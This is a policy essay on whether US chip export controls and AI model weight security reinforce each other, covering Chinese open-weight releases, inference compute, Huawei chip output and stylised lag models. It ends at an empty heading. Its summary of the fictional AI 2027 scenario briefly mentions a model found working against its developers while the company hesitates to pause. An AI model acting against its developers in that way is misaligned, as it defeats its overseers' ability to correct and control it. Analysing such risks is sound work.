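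Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models closed. Alibaba fitted that description. It had sold access to its largest "Max" models since January 2025 while publishing smaller ones. That spring it released three closed models in one week, including a new version of Qwen-Omni, whose earlier versions it had published. Digital Today, a South Korean outlet, quoted the company's explanation that the Omni models were relatively unpopular with developers.

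Alibaba then changed course twice. In August it published Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model that anyone could download, although *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that the public version handled only text and shorter inputs. In November it kept the next Max model, Qwen4-Max, closed. In early December it published a much smaller Qwen4 model that people could run on their own machines, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

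Other companies have kept publishing. Z.ai released the weights of GLM 5.2 in 2026, and Moonshot released those of its flagship in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) records. DeepSeek says it will stay with open weights, but its new policy sets conditions that depend on how a model compares with its rivals:

| Model's standing in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
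|---|---|
| Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| At least equal to the strongest open model, but below leading closed models | Risk analysis and mitigation, tests without external safety filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| At least equal to leading closed models | Sign-off by the committee and a documented safety margin below DeepSeek's "red lines" |

The policy would apply its strictest test to models that match the American frontier in a dangerous skill. But that frontier moves as other developers release better models, so a model that DeepSeek holds back today could face an easier test a few months later. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, which makes it hard to predict how long any delay would last.

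A shortage of chips gives Chinese developers one reason to keep publishing their models' weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own chips. Webster writes that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve customers while training new models. Chip controls may therefore delay Chinese models but also make developers more willing to publish them. More publishing would shorten the time that secrecy can keep a capability from everyone else.

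Beijing could stop the releases but so far has not. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead it to stop them, since the government already monitors online life closely, but thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests might.

A wider move to closed models would weaken the case against guarding weights only for countries and groups other than China. A Chinese developer that has matched an American model has the capability whether or not it publishes. Everyone else can get it once any developer publishes an equal model, so Alibaba's decision to withhold models achieves little while Moonshot releases models nearly as good as the frontier. If all the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing, criminals and smaller states could still try to steal weights from either American or Chinese companies. American weight security would then keep the capability from them only if Chinese developers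 guarded their own weights as well.

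## The argument that chip controls still matter after a theft

Anyone who steals or downloads a frontier model still needs chips to run it. A country with few chips can run few copies, so chip controls would still limit how much work it could get from a stolen model, even though they would no longer limit the model's quality. This argument assumes that what a country can do with AI depends more on its total compute than on the quality of its best model.

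### Total compute against the best single model

Heim made the case in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year and advised policymakers not to overreact. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a country with much less compute can still train a good one if it prioritizes doing so. Heim compared compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build a flagship product, but it can't make many or try many new designs. A chip shortage similarly limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many customers they can serve.

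Heim also suggested thinking of AI systems as "virtual employees", whose number depends on the number of chips. He wrote that the United States had roughly ten times as much compute as China and so could run about ten times as many virtual employees, although the shares in his own chart, 77 percent and 12 percent, give a ratio of about 6.4. He was writing about models that China trains itself, but a thief would be in the same position, with an equal model and fewer chips to run it on.

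Extra chips help a country only if it can use them. Miller noted in the ChinaTalk interview that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States, which suggested either that China had enough chips or that demand was weak. Moonshot's capacity shortage in July 2026 has since made it less doubtful that China could use more chips.

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Barath Harithas disagreed with the focus on national totals. Harithas projected that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025, and better ones, but argued that comparing totals "misidentifies the decisive factor". Harithas argued that China needs only enough chips under one developer's control to match the American frontier, much as a nuclear power can deter a rival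 that has more warheads. Harithas thought China could already match the clusters of about 100,000 chips behind the largest American training runs, and could perhaps keep up as they grew to 500,000. The controls would stop China only once a single model took millions of chips to train, which Harithas expected by 2030.

Harithas asked whether China can train a frontier model. A thief already has one, so the remaining limits are how many copies it can run and how quickly it can build a successor. Concentration also matters, because competing companies divide the American total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million worldwide, or an average of at most 8 percent each. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) put China's share at around 12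 percent. If both estimates are about right, a Chinese government that pooled every AI chip in the country could have given one project more compute than a typical leading American developer had, though it would have had to take those chips from companies that were using them. Heim's tenfold advantage describes the two economies, and any one American developer's advantage over a pooled Chinese project would be far smaller.

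### Why each task takes more compute

Early chatbots usually answered a question directly, in a few hundred tokens. A reasoning model first works through the problem in writing, which can take many thousands. Heim gave the example of an answer that used to take one second and now takes ten, during which nobody else can use the chips producing it. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, use even more compute because they keep running as they take actions and respond to the results. Somala's early 2025 essay *Ban the H20* added a third source of demand, AI systems that do AI research, since more compute allows more of them to work in parallel.

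Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and each produces 1,000 tokens a second, or about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in total. That is enough for 4.3 billion tasks a day if each task takes 2,000 tokens, which may be more than the country needs. If each task takes 200,000 tokens, it is enough for only 43 million, and the country may well run short. A chip gap that hardly mattered can therefore become important when models reason for longer on each task.

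Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, applied this reasoning to theft. He imagined a case where training runs stop growing while the compute used to answer each request rises a hundredfold. The same chips could then serve only a hundredth as many requests, and a thief would still have to pay to run the model, which would make up most of its cost. Ord concluded that this would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights.

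His first version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), made the claim without that qualifier eight months earlier. The later version also adds an exception for someone who wants only a few answers, such as information on obtaining a biological weapon, and so can spend a great deal of compute on each. In that case, longer reasoning makes theft more dangerous because it lets weaker models reach the necessary level of capability.

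The cost of a given task also falls quickly, by about tenfold a year according to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from the start of 2025. At that rate, a country with a tenth of its rival's chips could do as much of a given task next year as its rival does today. A shortage of chips therefore matters most for the newest and most demanding uses.

### Why memory matters for inference

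A model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights and the key-value cache from its memory. The cache is a record of the text so far, which saves the chip from reprocessing that text. One reading of the weights can serve many users' requests at once, but each request needs its own cache. The cache grows with every token, and Somala notes that in long tasks it can take up more memory than the weights. Reasoning models and agents produce long texts, so a chip can hold fewer of their caches at once.

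Fifteen H200s have about 2.1 terabytes of memory, so the two-terabyte model described earlier would leave only about a tenth of a terabyte for caches. Anyone who wanted to serve many users would need more chips or compressed weights.

According to Somala, chips typically use only about 10 percent of their arithmetic capacity when generating text, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training, because they spend so much time fetching data. A chip that is poor for training can therefore still be good for inference. Nvidia designed one such chip, the H20, to comply with the export rules. Compared with the H100, it had more memory (96 gigabytes to 80), could read from it faster, and produced up to 20 percent more tokens a second in some inference work. Somala wanted Washington to ban the H20 before China built up a large stock. The H200, which Washington may now license for sale to China, has 141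 gigabytes of memory and can read from it faster than either chip.

Older chips also stay useful longer for inference than for training, because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Somala estimated that a chip one generation old might deliver 60 to 70 percent of the current generation's inference performance. The location of chips also matters less for inference. Many of the "10,000-chip clusters" that Chinese companies announced were separate groups of chips in different places, which are hard to combine for a large training run but can each run copies of a finished model. Stealing a model would let China skip training, the step for which its chips are least suitable.

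One weakness in the argument that chip controls still work after a theft is that rules based on processing performance restrict training more than the use of a stolen model. Washington partly addressed this in December 2024 by restricting high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Heim thought the restriction would probably affect running models more than training them. But news of it had leaked in July, and by his account Chinese firms had stockpiled enough memory for the next few years.

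Somala went further and argued that China might overcome a chip shortage through efficiency. If it had a fifteenth as much hardware as the United States but ran models 30 times more efficiently, it could run twice as much inference. The figure of 30 is roughly the cost ratio between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which are different models. After a theft, both countries would run the same model, so any Chinese efficiency advantage would have to come from better software for running it. American companies could also adopt the methods DeepSeek has published.

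### How many copies a thief could run

A simple formula gives the number of copies a country can run at once:

copies running = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

A copy here means one conversation or agent at work, and many copies can share one set of weights. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and each copy needs 50, somewhat more than the minimum of 35 per user that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes. Each chip then supports 20 copies. A country with a million chips can run 20 million copies, while a thief with 100,000 chips can run 2 million copies of the same model and so gets a tenth of the labour.

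Whether that shortage matters depends on how many copies the thief needs:

| Use of the stolen model | Copies needed | Chips needed | Share of the thief's 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking campaign | 10,000 | 500 | 0.5 percent |
| A staff of AI researchers | 300,000 | 15,000 | 15 percent |
| AI workers throughout an economy | 20 million | 1,000,000 | Ten times the total |

Chip controls do little to prevent the hacking campaign. Ten thousand copies of the model could search for software flaws continuously on 500 chips, and no plausible restriction would leave a large country with fewer than that. A Chinese company could even rent 500 H100s from a single foreign data centre without reaching the threshold of about 760 in the November 2026 rule.

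The forum post on inference scaling suggests that terrorists who stole a frontier model would struggle to pay for enough chips to make much use of it. That may be true of tasks that require very long reasoning. For tasks that require less, a group would need little more than the few dozen chips needed to hold the weights and caches.

An estimate of 1,000 tokens a second per chip would be too high for a very large model. Dean considered a model with 10 trillion weights running on a chip that an American developer might design for inference in 2027. The compressed weights take up 5 terabytes of the chip's memory and the caches take up 11, which is enough for about 440 copies. The chip must read all 16 terabytes to produce one more token for each copy, and it can do this 45 times a second because it reads 720 terabytes a second. Dean counts this chip as equal to 200 H100s in memory speed, so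 the equivalent of one H100 produces only about 100 tokens a second. At that rate the hacking campaign would need 5,000 chips instead of 500, which is still well within China's means but too many to rent in one place under the new rule. The thief would still have a tenth of the labour, because the lower rate affects both countries equally.

Dean also calculated that a thousand of these future chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster arrangement produces less than a tenth as many tokens in total. A thief with few chips would therefore have to choose between running many copies and running them fast.

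### Research after a theft

Anyone using a stolen model to build its successor needs compute to run copies of the model that propose and code new ideas, and more compute to test those ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that AI developers already spend most of their compute on experiments. It adds that some new methods save more compute in larger training runs, so developers with many chips gain more from them.

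Dean expected experiments to become the main bottleneck once AI systems did most of the research. In his forecast for late 2027, the leading developer uses 6 percent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 percent for their experiments. Running more researchers would achieve little, because there would not be enough chips to test their ideas. In the illustrative example, 300,000 AI researchers took up 15,000 of the thief's chips. At the ratio in Dean's forecast, their experiments would take another 87,500. The total of 102,500 is slightly more than the thief's whole supply, leaving no chips to train new models or serve customers.

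Suppose this shortage makes the thief's research half as fast as the American developer's. A year after the theft, the thief will be where the American developer was after six months. By then the American developer will have a better model to do its research, which may widen the gap further. Somala argued that even a small initial lead in inference capacity could compound in this way until it was decisive. Heim described a slower version of this process in the ChinaTalk interview. A company with fewer chips serves fewer users, collects less data and revenue from them, and so can buy fewer chips for the next model. He added that Chinese state subsidies could make up for some of the lost revenue.

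The gap might not keep growing. Epoch AI notes that a shortage of compute also pushes developers to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while richer developers tend to stick with methods they trust. A slower rival can catch up if the leader's research starts to have diminishing returns, and a thief may also steal again.

### The theft in "AI 2027"

The best-known attempt to work out these effects month by month is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), a fictional scenario. Dean's forecast is a supplement to it. In the scenario, the leading American developer is "OpenBrain" and the leading Chinese developer is "DeepCent". In mid-2026, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain.

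In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. The model has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's research into better AI methods. DeepCent gets it running and trains it further. By August, the government has given DeepCent almost all of China's compute, which is 10 percent of the world total, compared with 20 percent for OpenBrain and 70 percent for all American companies. DeepCent is still progressing only half as fast as OpenBrain, "mainly due to the compute deficit". AI now speeds up research into methods 25-fold in the United States and tenfold in China.

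At this point in the scenario, China is two months behind, and AI 2027 projects that the gap will grow because Washington has tightened its chip controls. China has also lost its last spy at OpenBrain, so DeepCent will have to train its own models from now on. With methods improving at 10 to 25 times the normal pace, a two-month gap equals 20 to 50 months of ordinary progress.

The scenario also supports the people who worry most about theft. DeepCent is six months behind before it steals Agent-2 and two months behind afterwards, despite its shortage of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's authors, says that China "maintains near-parity". When OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model is working against them, the company is reluctant to pause because DeepCent is close behind. This is the loss of time for safety work that Aschenbrenner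 feared. The chip shortage also creates dangers in the story, as Chinese officials discuss a second theft and some urge action against Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made.

None of this is evidence that a real theft would go the same way. The scenario's theft is set two months from now, the half-speed figure was meant as a plausible guess, and Dean described the forecast of how developers would divide their compute as "exploratory and uncertain". The AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), also found that measured progress during 2025 ran at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the same group, then moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

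### Whether insecure weights make chip controls pointless

The claim that chip controls are pointless without weight security is about right for hacking and other uses that need only a few thousand copies of the model. The controls hardly hinder these uses once the weights are stolen, so a government that fears these uses most has to prevent the theft.

Heim's remark that leaks from American developers "completely" undermine the controls is wrong for uses that need millions of copies of a model, and probably wrong for AI research, where experiments take up so many chips. His own work on total compute is the best argument against it. If Washington dropped the controls because developers could not guard their weights, a thief could also buy the chips it lacked. How much the controls would still achieve after a theft depends on whether they keep China short of chips that are good at inference,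 and rules written mainly to prevent large training runs may not do that.

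## The argument that neither restriction can hold for long

Chip controls limit what a thief can do with a stolen model only while China stays short of chips. Some critics think the shortage will not last, because Chinese engineers will find ways to use fewer chips and Chinese factories will make more of them. They also doubt that any country can keep knowledge about AI to itself. If they are right, chip controls and weight security will both delay China only briefly.

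### Why sceptics expect the restrictions to fail

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI. It appeared in January, two days after DeepSeek's models set off a fall in American technology shares. It argues that "scarcity fosters innovation", because companies short of compute have to find efficient methods while those with plenty feel little pressure to do so. It predicts that China will eventually make its own leading chips and will by then have the efficient methods too. It advises Washington to outpace China through investment and light regulation.

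Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that AI laboratories adapt around hardware limits. Besides DeepSeek, it cites the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone that the Chinese company Huawei released in 2023 despite American controls. It concludes only that people will get round any single point of control, not that restrictions are futile, and proposes several layers instead: limits on training compute, limits on which queries people can run on a model, and identity checks on cloud customers. The query limits and identity checks would miss anyone who runs a stolen or downloaded model on their own chips.

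Just Security makes the broadest case, which is that innovation now comes from Shenzhen, Seoul, Bangalore and Munich as well as Silicon Valley, and developers everywhere build on one another's open releases. They have built more than 200,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. On this view, Washington should worry less about what China can copy and more about whether the best engineers still want to build companies in the United States.

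This argument applies better to algorithmic secrets than to weights, because a developer who uses openly released methods still has to train the model. Just Security was also arguing against a proposal to stop American developers from publishing weights, which is different from protecting weights that a developer has chosen not to publish.

Critics of chip controls often conflate three claims: that the controls make Chinese developers more efficient, that they speed up China's own chip industry, and that they reduce American companies' sales and influence. Each could be true even if the others were false.

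### Whether scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, described the efficiency work to a House committee (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). He said Chinese developers rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's weights for each token. DeepSeek invented a way to process long texts with less compute and memory, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot built one of its models to work with four bits per weight. At that precision, a model with a trillion weights takes up half a terabyte instead of two. American companies work on the same techniques, but Chinese ones depend on them more, "largely out of necessity".

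Besides export controls, Chan cites a shortage of money as a reason. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. On average, each American company planned to spend roughly nine times Alibaba's annual figure. Chinese developers would therefore have to economise even if Washington lifted the controls.

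A tenfold gap in chips stays tenfold when both sides use the same methods, so greater efficiency does not by itself close a gap in compute. The gap narrows only if Chinese methods improve faster than American ones and American developers do not copy them. The table assumes that American methods become three times as efficient each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, and that neither side copies the other.

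| Yearly improvement in Chinese methods | Time to close a tenfold gap in chips |
|---|---|
| Threefold | Never |
| Fourfold | 8 years |
| Sixfold | 3.3 years |
| Ninefold | 2.1 years |

Scarcity would therefore have to make Chinese methods improve twice as fast as American ones for more than three years. In practice the gap would close more slowly, because Chinese developers publish many of their methods and American developers can use them. Having few chips also makes it harder to test new ideas. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, as McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

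Some methods might help the side with less computing power more. Huawei is short of fast memory, so a method that let models run well on slower memory could be especially useful to it. But Epoch AI points out that the same advance would also help Nvidia, which is short of memory too. The efficiency argument, like the one about stolen methods, is strongest when the worry is a fixed capability such as expert hacking.

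### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. McGuire compared its likely output with Nvidia's, using a median case based on the higher public estimates and a high case that doubled them.

| Year | Huawei chips, median case | Huawei chips, high case | Nvidia chips | Huawei's total computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case |
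|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | About 5 percent |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | About 4 percent |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | About 2 percent |

In the median case, Huawei's share starts below 3 percent and falls to 1 percent by 2027. It falls in both cases, although Huawei makes many more chips each year, because Nvidia's chips improve faster. McGuire expected the best American chip to be about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025 and seventeen times as powerful by late 2027.

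The high case for 2025 was close to correct. The research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China that year, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The sceptics can fairly say that most analysts underestimated Huawei, but a twofold error matters little when the gap is twentyfold or more.

Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. In computing power, Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's total. Even at the ends of Epoch's ranges most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6 percent. These estimates compare the chips' rated performance, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

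The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output most. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use slower memory and are designed mainly for the first stage of inference, in which the model reads the user's text. The remaining 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might produce the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. On optimistic assumptions about new memory factories, it might reach 12 to 18 million in 2030, which is still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

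SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic and estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, will be able to process 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. If SMIC used them all for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. But a die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, is unusable without memory and packaging. Chan disagrees with Epoch AI and thinks the main bottleneck is the capacity to make advanced dies. American and allied controls affect the supply of both dies and memory, since they restrict China's access to the best chipmaking equipment and to foreign memory.

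Adding other companies would probably widen the gap. Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026. But Google also designs its own chips, and McGuire estimated that Google's 2025 output alone had about a third of the computing power of Nvidia's.

Figures for China's self-sufficiency look much more favourable to the sceptics. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 percent of the market before 2023. Both these and the less favourable figures can be right, because IDC counted cards, whatever their power, in a market that the controls had already restricted. Of about 4 million cards, Nvidia shipped 2.2 million and Chinese companies 1.65 million. If Nvidia had shipped none, the Chinese share would have risen to about 90 percent without any increase in Chinese chips. Something like this may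 now have happened. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's share of the Chinese market at zero. A high domestic share shows that China relies less on American chips, but not that it has enough chips.

### Whether the controls speed up China's chip industry

China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. The chipmaker SMIC was founded in 2000, and in 2014 the government set out to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. But Chan argues that American restrictions, beginning in the first Trump administration, turned this ambition into an urgent national effort. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term.

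Some evidence supports this argument. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. These customers also help Huawei improve its software, because running large models on Ascend chips exposes faults that it can fix. Epoch AI thinks this feedback could eventually make Huawei's chips more competitive than their specifications suggest, although Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

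Chip controls give Huawei customers by keeping Nvidia out, while controls on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make for them. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Extra demand therefore produces few extra chips now, but the revenue can pay for research and factories that produce more in the 2030s.

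Huawei also has a long-term plan that depends little on the equipment Washington controls. It intends to stack layers of computing circuits to fit more circuits into a chip without the machines that print the finest features. Epoch AI found that export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding the layers. But Huawei does not plan to stack circuits in an AI chip until 2030, and Nvidia is likely to do so two years earlier with denser circuits.

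Lifting the controls would probably not end China's push for self-sufficiency. In 2025 Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20, which McGuire saw as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Washington then approved the much more powerful H200, but Nvidia says Chinese restrictions still kept it from selling all the chips covered by its licences. Beijing may be holding out for still better chips, but it may simply want Chinese companies to buy from Huawei.

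### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Huang thinks the controls make the United States lose influence as well as money. In remarks to House committees on 1 December 2026, he argued that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market where it could build up its scale, technology and standards. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) quotes his comparison with 5G mobile networks, for which Huawei became a leading supplier. He did not want the United States to "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China" in the same way. Two days later, in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, he said that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology, and that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other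 country.

Nvidia has lost sales in China, which provided 20 to 25 percent of its revenue before the controls. In May 2025 Huang valued the Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion. In the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, H200 shipments to Chinese customers brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. But while chips are scarce, the company loses less than the missing Chinese revenue. McGuire wrote that Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand, so it can sell other customers many of the chips it would have sent to China. Sending those chips to China would also leave fewer for American buyers, which is hard to reconcile with Huang's wish to put them first.

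Nvidia's case also depends on how far Huawei is behind. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* quotes Huang's remark that China was "right behind us". If that were true, the controls would achieve little, and selling chips would give China little that it could not make itself. But if Huawei is as far behind as the production estimates suggest, large sales would greatly increase China's computing power. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China could make on its own in any year until at least 2028 or 2029.

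The 5G comparison describes a risk for the 2030s better than it describes the present. Huawei is interested in markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But Huawei cannot meet demand in China, so it has few chips to export. In late 2025, McGuire found no evidence that a Chinese company owned and ran a large AI data centre outside China.

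Huang has made little headway in Congress. At the Senate hearing, Republican committee chairman Tim Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, the door "must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang also conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), which makes it harder to argue that Washington can control where licensed chips end up.

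### Whether China is running a different race

Chan questions the focus on frontier models, arguing that Chinese policymakers are less interested in building AGI than in using AI throughout manufacturing, health care, education and government. China is competing in efficiency, adoption and bringing AI into the physical world. Trailing the best American model by some months might matter little in any of these areas.

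Free, downloadable models have helped China in the race for adoption. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In robotics, China can draw on its factories and suppliers of batteries, sensors and electronics. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and carmakers such as Xiaomi and NIO are testing humanoids on their assembly lines. Chan thinks American companies lead in self-driving cars and in AI models for robots, but may struggle to build the machines in such numbers.

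If Chan is right, the lag is a poor measure of economic competition, but chip controls may still matter. A robot may need only a small model running on its own chip, but an AI service for hundreds of millions of people needs a lot of compute in data centres. A race for adoption could therefore make China's total supply of chips more important than the quality of its best model.

Weight security would matter less if China needed only good-enough models for its economy. But an intelligence service that wants to break into foreign networks may still want the best model, whatever the economic planners prefer, and Chan notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about achieving AGI. If AI systems come to do most AI research, whoever leads the frontier race could win the other races too, by improving everything else faster.

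In the testimony, Chan calls export controls "partial solutions" and recommends using them selectively while putting more effort into American energy supply, open models and computing for academic research. China added more than 540 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, so electricity may limit China less than chips do.

### What would show the sceptics right

The sceptics would have a much better case if China's domestic chip supply grew faster than the American supply for several years. It is already growing faster by number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output nearly doubled in 2026, while Nvidia's rose by about 30 percent. By computing power, the comparison depends on which chips count as domestic. If chips with foreign memory count, Huawei's output could fall relative to Nvidia's after 2026 as Huawei runs out of that memory. If only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory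 count, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to shrink from about 200-fold in 2026 to 100-fold in 2028.

Huawei compares better still with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips read from memory, which is usually what limits inference. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output on this measure to rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028, again with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

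Faster growth from such a low base would take a long time to close the gap. If Nvidia's lead in computing power kept halving every two years after 2028, Huawei would draw level around 2041. China could catch up sooner if it learned to make extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest features on chips. Chan cites a report that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype, but commercial use is probably years away. The sceptics may well be right that the controls will not hold for decades, but people who expect the most dangerous AI within a few years can still want them.

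A lag that shrank while Washington tightened the controls would be more direct evidence. The year 2026 is a poor test, because Washington loosened the rules on the H200 in January and tightened those on rented chips in November. The next two years could be a better test if the rental rule stays in force and Washington licenses few chips for China. Even then, the effect would be delayed, since developers may have trained the models they release in early 2027 on chips they rented before the rule. The lag could also shrink because Chinese developers stole weights or distilled American models, which would show that they had found a way round the controls rather than learned to do without the chips.

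## When the two policies strengthen each other and when one replaces the other

How much chip controls or weight security can achieve depends on which other routes to the same capability stay open. A few simple calculations show which assumptions support each of the competing arguments.

### What makes two policies complements

Choose a measure of success, such as the number of months by which China trails, and compare four cases: neither policy, chip controls only, security only, and both. The policies are complements if chip controls gain more when the weights are secure than when they are not:

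success with both − success with security only > success with chip controls only − success with neither

If the left side is smaller, the policies are substitutes. If the two sides are equal, the policies are independent, and each has the same effect with or without the other.

Milgrom and Roberts used this test in *Complementarities and Systems* (1994) to explain why foreign attempts to copy single features of Japanese business often failed. They chose a definition broad enough to cover government policies. Mathematicians call a measure of success supermodular when the policies are complements and submodular when they are substitutes (Yildiz, *Supermodularity*, lecture slides).

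The test is symmetric, so if security adds nine months to the value of chip controls, chip controls add the same amount to the value of security. But two complements need not depend on each other equally, because one policy may still achieve a lot on its own while the other achieves nothing on its own.

The four models below are original. They use illustrative numbers to show how the answer changes with the assumptions, not to estimate real lags.

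### If theft always succeeds

Suppose a rival wants to match one new American model and takes the fastest route available, so its lag is the time that route takes. Training an equal model takes 3 months without chip controls and 12 months with them. Stealing the weights and getting them running takes 1 month, but strong security prevents it.

| Policies | Own training | Theft | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
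| Neither | 3 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Chip controls only | 12 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Security only | 3 months | Impossible | 3 months |
| Both | 12 months | Impossible | 12 months |

Chip controls alone gain nothing, because the rival steals the model instead of training one. Security alone gains 2 months, and both policies together gain 11 months. People who worry that theft would undo chip controls have this situation in mind.

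Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) contrasts cases where the smallest contribution decides the result with cases where only the largest counts. His example, as Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along part of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so raising the others doesn't help. Brooks objects that an islander could also build a dyke on the inland side and keep their own land dry. Chip controls may offer a similar second line of defence if they limit what a thief can do with a stolen model.

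Milgrom and Roberts also showed that two changes can be worthwhile together even if neither is worthwhile alone. Suppose each policy costs the equivalent of three months of lead. After costs, chip controls alone would leave the United States three months worse off and security alone would leave it one month worse off, so a government that judged each policy separately would adopt neither. Adopting both would leave it five months better off.

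Military planners have used more detailed models of the same kind. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models a country that wants its first nuclear weapons as soon as possible and an opponent that can delay some of the work. The country can choose among three methods of enriching uranium. Without interference, the project takes 260 weeks. Delaying two well-chosen tasks extends it to 356 weeks if the country does not notice, and to 348 if it sees the delays coming and changes its plans. Adapting saves only eight weeks because one of the best tasks to delay, loading the enrichment equipment, is part of all three methods.

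Chips play a role in AI similar to uranium's in nuclear weapons, a comparison Hendrycks and colleagues also draw. Every route to a frontier capability needs some chips, but a shortage slows theft much less than training. Another limit of the comparison is that stolen weights are much closer to a finished product than enriched uranium is. In the nuclear model, a country that buys enriched uranium still needs 208 weeks to build a weapon.

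### If theft sometimes fails

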